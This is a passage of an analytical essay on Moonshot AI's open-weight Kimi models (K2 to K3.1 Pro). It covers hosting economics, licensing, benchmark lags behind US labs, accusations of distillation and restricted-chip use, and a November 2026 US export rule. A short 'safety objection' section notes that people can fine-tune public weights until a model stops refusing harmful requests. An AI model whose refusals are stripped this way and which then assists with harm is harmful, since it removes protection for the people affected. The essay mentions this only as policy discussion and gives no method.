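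This worked quickly with K2. *Born To Be Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the American chip company Groq was soon running K2 at about 200 tokens per second, compared with 45 measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Users got a faster Kimi without Moonshot needing more GPUs.

However, the extra capacity helps only with inference, not with training the next Kimi. If customers who would otherwise have used Moonshot's servers go to Groq, Moonshot could use some of its own chips for training instead, but Groq would get the money those customers pay.

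Small users can't contribute much capacity, because the models are so large. When K2.5 came out in January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison expected that one way to run it at home would be on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, at $10,000 apiece. K3 takes up roughly 1.5 terabytes, which would nearly fill three of those machines and leave little memory for processing text. Coarser rounding can shrink a model. The company Unsloth used it to reduce K2 to 250 gigabytes, or about two bits per parameter, but rounding that coarsely usually lowers quality somewhat. So most people will use K3 through a company with a data center. That is compatible with Chan's argument, which depends on such companies, but it weakens the hope that open models will spread control of AI beyond a small group.

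### What do outside developers give back?

A second advantage is that developers can build on an open model. Fortune reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the popular coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its top products on K2.5. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz thinks Cursor had little choice, because K2.5 was eight weeks old at the time and the American open model he compares it with was eight months old. He says Cursor's version came close to the best models at an eighth of the price. Moonshot replied, "This is the open model ecosystem we love to support."

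Cursor is a good counterexample to Yang's remark about unvalidated contributions, since its maker, Anysphere, had the money to train K2.5 further and the customers to test the result. But K2.5's license doesn't require Anysphere to share its improvements. Moonshot gained publicity and proof that its model was worth building on, but Yang's critics in 2024, who spoke of open models catching up through collaboration, might have hoped for more.

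Users of open models can also give developers feedback. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, in ChinaTalk's translation, Lin Junyang of Alibaba recalled that his team had released a small experimental model so that students could afford to work with it. Phone makers then asked for a slightly larger one, and acquaintances in Korea told him that Qwen understood no Korean, a problem that was easy to fix. Moonshot could learn from its users in the same way, although few students or phone makers can run a model the size of K3.

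Other labs are the most important contributors. K2 borrowed much of its design from DeepSeek, and the investor Bill Gurley, whom AI Proem cites, thinks Chinese labs improve faster because they can build on each other's open models. A company short of chips doesn't have to run the experiments that other labs have already run and published. Moonshot accepts that American labs benefit too, presumably because it would lose more by being cut off from other Chinese labs' work than by letting OpenAI read about its own. It could publish only its weights or only its methods, but it has mostly published both.

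### Who gets the money?

Low prices are also part of the appeal. In September 2025, according to The Wire China, Moonshot charged $3.10 for a quantity of tokens that cost $11.25 from OpenAI. Anthropic had just barred sales to Chinese companies, and Peng expected K2 to pick up some of Anthropic's customers. Openness helps keep prices low because any host can undercut Moonshot, though this hurts Moonshot's margins.

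Chan points out that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own servers after other companies start hosting the model. That is true, but customers need a reason to prefer Moonshot. AI Proem argued that Moonshot depends on other companies choosing its model for their platforms and could lose out to a cheaper open one, whereas OpenAI controls everything from the model to the app and keeps its users' data. Much of the value can also go to companies that build on the model, such as Cursor. Fortune reported in July 2026 that SpaceX planned to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Moonshot had reportedly raised money two months earlier at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). The planned price for Cursor was three times that valuation, though Cursor is much more than the model it used.

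K2's license does little about this. It is the MIT license, one of the most permissive in software, with one added condition. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, companies that use the model commercially must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The Decoder suspects that Moonshot was worried about American companies using Chinese models without admitting it. The license doesn't require companies of any size to pay Moonshot.

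Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17, 2026, and released the weights on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Developers could then download, adapt and deploy the model. In the ten days before the weights were released, Moonshot had no competition from other hosts, but it had too little computing power to serve all the customers who came.

### The safety objection

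A closed lab can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. Once the weights are public, none of this works on copies that other people run. Users can also train a model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Landay also worries that outsiders can't fully examine where an open-weight model came from or what is in it.

Asked about AI risk in general, Yang said that nobody can say there is no risk, "but we can do a lot of things", according to The AI Corner's summary. For example, a lab can leave dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of a model's training data.

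This is a sensible safeguard for an open model, because removing a model's refusals can't unlock a skill it never learned. Someone would have to teach it the skill, which takes data and compute. But hacking probably draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot wants its models to have, so leaving out a specific body of text offers only limited protection. Moonshot released K3's weights on schedule, so if it would ever close a model because of growing danger, K3 evidently didn't reach that point.

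### Was Yang wrong in 2024?

Some of what Yang said now looks wrong. He thought capital would gather in closed labs, but Moonshot's reported valuation rose from about $3.3 billion in late 2024 to $20 billion in May 2026, and by September it was preparing to list in Hong Kong and still raising money quickly, according to Caixin Global (2026). Investors were putting large sums into AI generally, so openness may not explain the rise, but it clearly didn't keep them away. Moonshot also kept selling access to K2, although his remark about laggards implied that the model would be worthless to its owner.

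Yang had said that leaders would keep their models closed and laggards might open theirs, and the core of that argument held up. When Moonshot published K2, it had lost ground to DeepSeek in China and was behind the American labs. OpenAI and Google now publish some models but keep their best ones closed. Meta fits the theory less well, since it moved from open models to closed development in 2025 without being in the lead.

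The simplest explanation is that Moonshot's position changed more than Yang's reasoning did. Keeping Kimi closed made sense when it was one of China's most admired products, but much less sense once DeepSeek was giving away something as good. Yang's 2024 and 2026 views directly conflict only if Moonshot catches up. His earlier view implies that Moonshot should then stop publishing its best model, but his later view is that open models will win at that point.

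## How well have his forecasts held up?

In February 2024 Yang made four forecasts specific enough to check. He expected Moonshot to train a model with 10^26 FLOPs within a year, which was almost certainly wrong. He did not expect GPUs to be a major bottleneck for at least one to two years, and that held for about a year at best. He also thought the gap to the American labs might be shrinking, and that in two or three years the top Chinese companies would be more likely to lead in some respects. Those two forecasts look fairly good, although American progress has not flattened out as he expected.

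### Training scale and the supply of chips

Yang's deadline for reaching 10^26 FLOPs of training compute was February 2025. He gave little support for the number. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, a translation on the forum LessWrong, he adds only that resources "will eventually be allocated reasonably". Moonshot's models were still closed at the deadline, and their training compute isn't public. But Kimi K2, released five months later, was trained with about a thirtieth of the target compute, so it's very unlikely that an earlier Moonshot model had reached it.

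Kimi K3 probably fell short too. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters reaches the target only after training on this much text:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times (104 \times 10^{9})} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

That is 160 trillion tokens, about ten times what K2 trained on. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so K3 may have come closer to 10^26 than this suggests. Still, Moonshot was probably below that threshold in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline.

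The GPU forecast covered a period ending between February 2025 and February 2026. It may have been right for the first year. But by November 2025, Moonshot was working with H800s, which it could no longer order from Nvidia, and could not afford to offer a million-token context.

The shortage became obvious to customers in July 2026, when Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions days after launching K3. It then sought to sell K3 on other companies' hardware. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage in August. Such a deal would fix a weakness of open weights, since Moonshot would earn money when other companies run its model.

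Moonshot also wanted more chips for training. In late July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) described plans for a successor much larger than K3 and a search for more Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, B300 and GB300. The United States does not let Nvidia sell these chips to Chinese companies without a license.

### How close did Kimi K3 come?

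Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Tests by others matter more, because a company can choose which benchmarks to publish, but they put K3 in roughly the same place.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Claude Fable 5 at 60. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles the index from nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that the model came second on the index of another tester, Vals AI, and first in Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on how well they build the visible part of websites.

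K3 also came second, behind Fable 5, in a private Artificial Analysis test of long knowledge-work tasks. Willison quoted its Elo rating as 1547, which is 732 points higher than Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. On the usual Elo scale, K3 would be expected to win about 98.5% of direct comparisons with K2.6. K3 cost $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only a little less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

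SemiAnalysis had said that Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier, but even it was fairly impressed by K3. In August, its *Are Open Models Catching Up?* found that K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as closed models. K3's high rank did not last, however. On September 1, closed models held the top four places on the Intelligence Index and open models held the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

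### The gap in December 2026

Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got closer still. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. It uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind in January 2025.

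On December 3, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier version, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before. The lag had grown from 64 to 93 days because 29 days had passed since K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Counted the same way, K3 was 195 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro's weights replaced it. A lag measured on release day therefore understates how far behind Moonshot is between releases, because the lag keeps growing until its next model comes out.

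Even so, Yang was right that the gap was shrinking. When he spoke in February 2024, GPT-4 was eleven months old and no Chinese company had matched it. Tang Jie still doubted in January 2026 that the gap was shrinking, though he said only that it "may not have narrowed", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

Yang's forecast has held up better than the S-curve he gave as the reason for it. Raschka's figures imply that the best public American score rose by at most about 14 points between early June and the start of September 2026, and then by about 31 in the next three months. If anything, the leaders were speeding up. Moonshot shortened its lag by improving quickly itself, and a three-month lag now means a larger difference in ability than it did in the summer.

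Other measurements give somewhat longer lags, though for open models in general. Mozilla used data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and Mozilla estimates that open ones are 4.4 months behind. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

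$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

The length has doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile because it assumes that their developers can keep up the pace once there is nobody left to learn from, and that they can get the chips.

Epoch AI's general index also shows an average lag of about four months. Epoch estimates a longer lag of six to seven months in hacking skills (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), where the best open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rather than a Kimi model.

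All of these figures compare Moonshot with publicly available models. The gap to unreleased American models is larger, and outsiders can't measure it. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The full lag is the public lag plus the time an American lab keeps a model to itself, minus the time Moonshot does. If an American lab used a model internally for four months before release and Moonshot for one, K3.1 Pro's lag would be six months instead of three. The difference matters most if labs use their best models to develop the next ones, which Yang predicted in March 2026 they would increasingly do.

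His forecast of Chinese leads came true to a modest extent. K3 led Frontend Code Arena, and K3.1 Pro leads the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, by 14 points, or about three months, on Raschka's index. But China leads in open models partly because the strongest American labs keep their best models closed. No Kimi model has led the main overall rankings.

### Did K3's performance come from Moonshot's own work?

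On July 22, 2026, five days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it trained K3 on Fable's answers. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), he also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that secretly distill American models, according to China Money Network.

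Both accusations affect how strongly K3 supports Yang's ideas. Yu (2026) writes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the model drew attention for coming close to the leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. If Moonshot had large numbers of GB300s, its resources were less limited than people thought, and any distillation would have added to them.

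Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, credited its architecture instead, and has published evidence for this. DeepLearning.AI reports that in one of Moonshot's experiments, a model with the attention residuals used in K3 matched an ordinary one after 20% less training compute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also disagreed with the White House's account, but his view shouldn't count for much because he has an interest in selling chips to China.

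The public evidence for distillation is thin. Kratsios cited information held by the government, which outsiders can't check. The most specific number comes from Anthropic, which in September counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges with its models across several Chinese developers. That total doesn't show how many of the exchanges were Moonshot's or how many Moonshot used for training. At a generous 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would come to about 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of the text K2 trained on. However, fine-tuning takes far less data than pre-training, so a few billion tokens of good answers could help a lot there.

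The dates also limit what Fable could have contributed. According to Raschka's figures, Fable 5 arrived around June 9, five and a half weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. Pre-training a model of K3's size takes months, so most of it must have been over by then. Unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable, distillation could have improved K3's later training but can't explain the whole model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

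K3's open weights don't settle the matter, because they reveal the architecture but not the training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. Moonshot could best clear itself by publishing K3's recipe, but that would also help its competitors. On the available evidence, some distillation is plausible, but it's very unlikely to be the main reason for K3's results.

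There is better evidence that Moonshot used restricted chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by the news site The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development. But this wasn't necessarily illegal. Chinese companies need a license to buy these chips, but Hess (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that as recently as early November, American law did not stop cloud companies from renting them to Chinese customers. Kratsios's claim that Moonshot acquired servers is therefore more serious than the claim that it used some in Thailand.

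In November, Bloomberg reported on financing documents that point to restricted chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes them. The documents describe a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). The owner, a Beijing company that calls itself a drone distributor, had bought the servers from a seller of alcoholic drinks and used its contract with Moonshot as security for a bank loan. Moonshot said the documents were inaccurate and that it had no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

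The deal described in these documents can't explain K3's performance, because it dates from August, after K3's release. It was also small, at 256 chips if each server held the usual eight. Bloomberg estimated that the price was about 350% above the American rate, so if the documents are genuine, Moonshot was willing to pay about four and a half times what an American competitor would.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

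Renting compute abroad has been much harder since November 19, 2026, because of a new US rule. In a press release, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, said that the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a license if they know that the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. This also applies if a data center bought its chips for other customers and later turns them over to Chinese ones.

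"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s, or 330 B200s by Cornelißen's figures. It applies to each data center, or to a group of data centers that work as one.

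This is very little for a frontier lab. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for K2, 750 H100s could repeat K2's pre-training in about four months, but 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026) cites a CNBC report from earlier in November that Moonshot wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. If those were B200s, they would match about 18,000 H100s and could do 10^26 operations in a little over five months. That would finally have put Yang's 2024 target within reach, but that many chips would be about 24 times the new limit.

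Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its compute abroad. Data centers that already provide more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may face restrictions on future chip purchases. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

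Anonymous insiders expect the rule to slow Moonshot down, according to Cornelißen, who draws on German coverage of reports by Reuters and The Information. They expect that if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, with Kimi K4 arriving around the middle of 2027. That loss isn't certain, since BIS could grant licenses and is taking comments on the rule until January 19. The new restrictions could also delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into 2027. Zhipu had planned to release it in November and was now aiming for the end of the year.

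These estimates don't come from Yang, and the denials about distillation and the Qingyang servers came from Moonshot as a company. Yang's efficiency methods will matter more if Moonshot has fewer chips to train on. But Moonshot planned to make K4 much larger than K3, and a larger model needs more compute even with better training methods. Moonshot could release smaller updates in the meantime, as it did with K3.1 Pro. If it releases nothing stronger before July 2027, it will be ten months behind the public American models by then, nearly as far behind as the best Chinese labs were when Yang made his forecasts.
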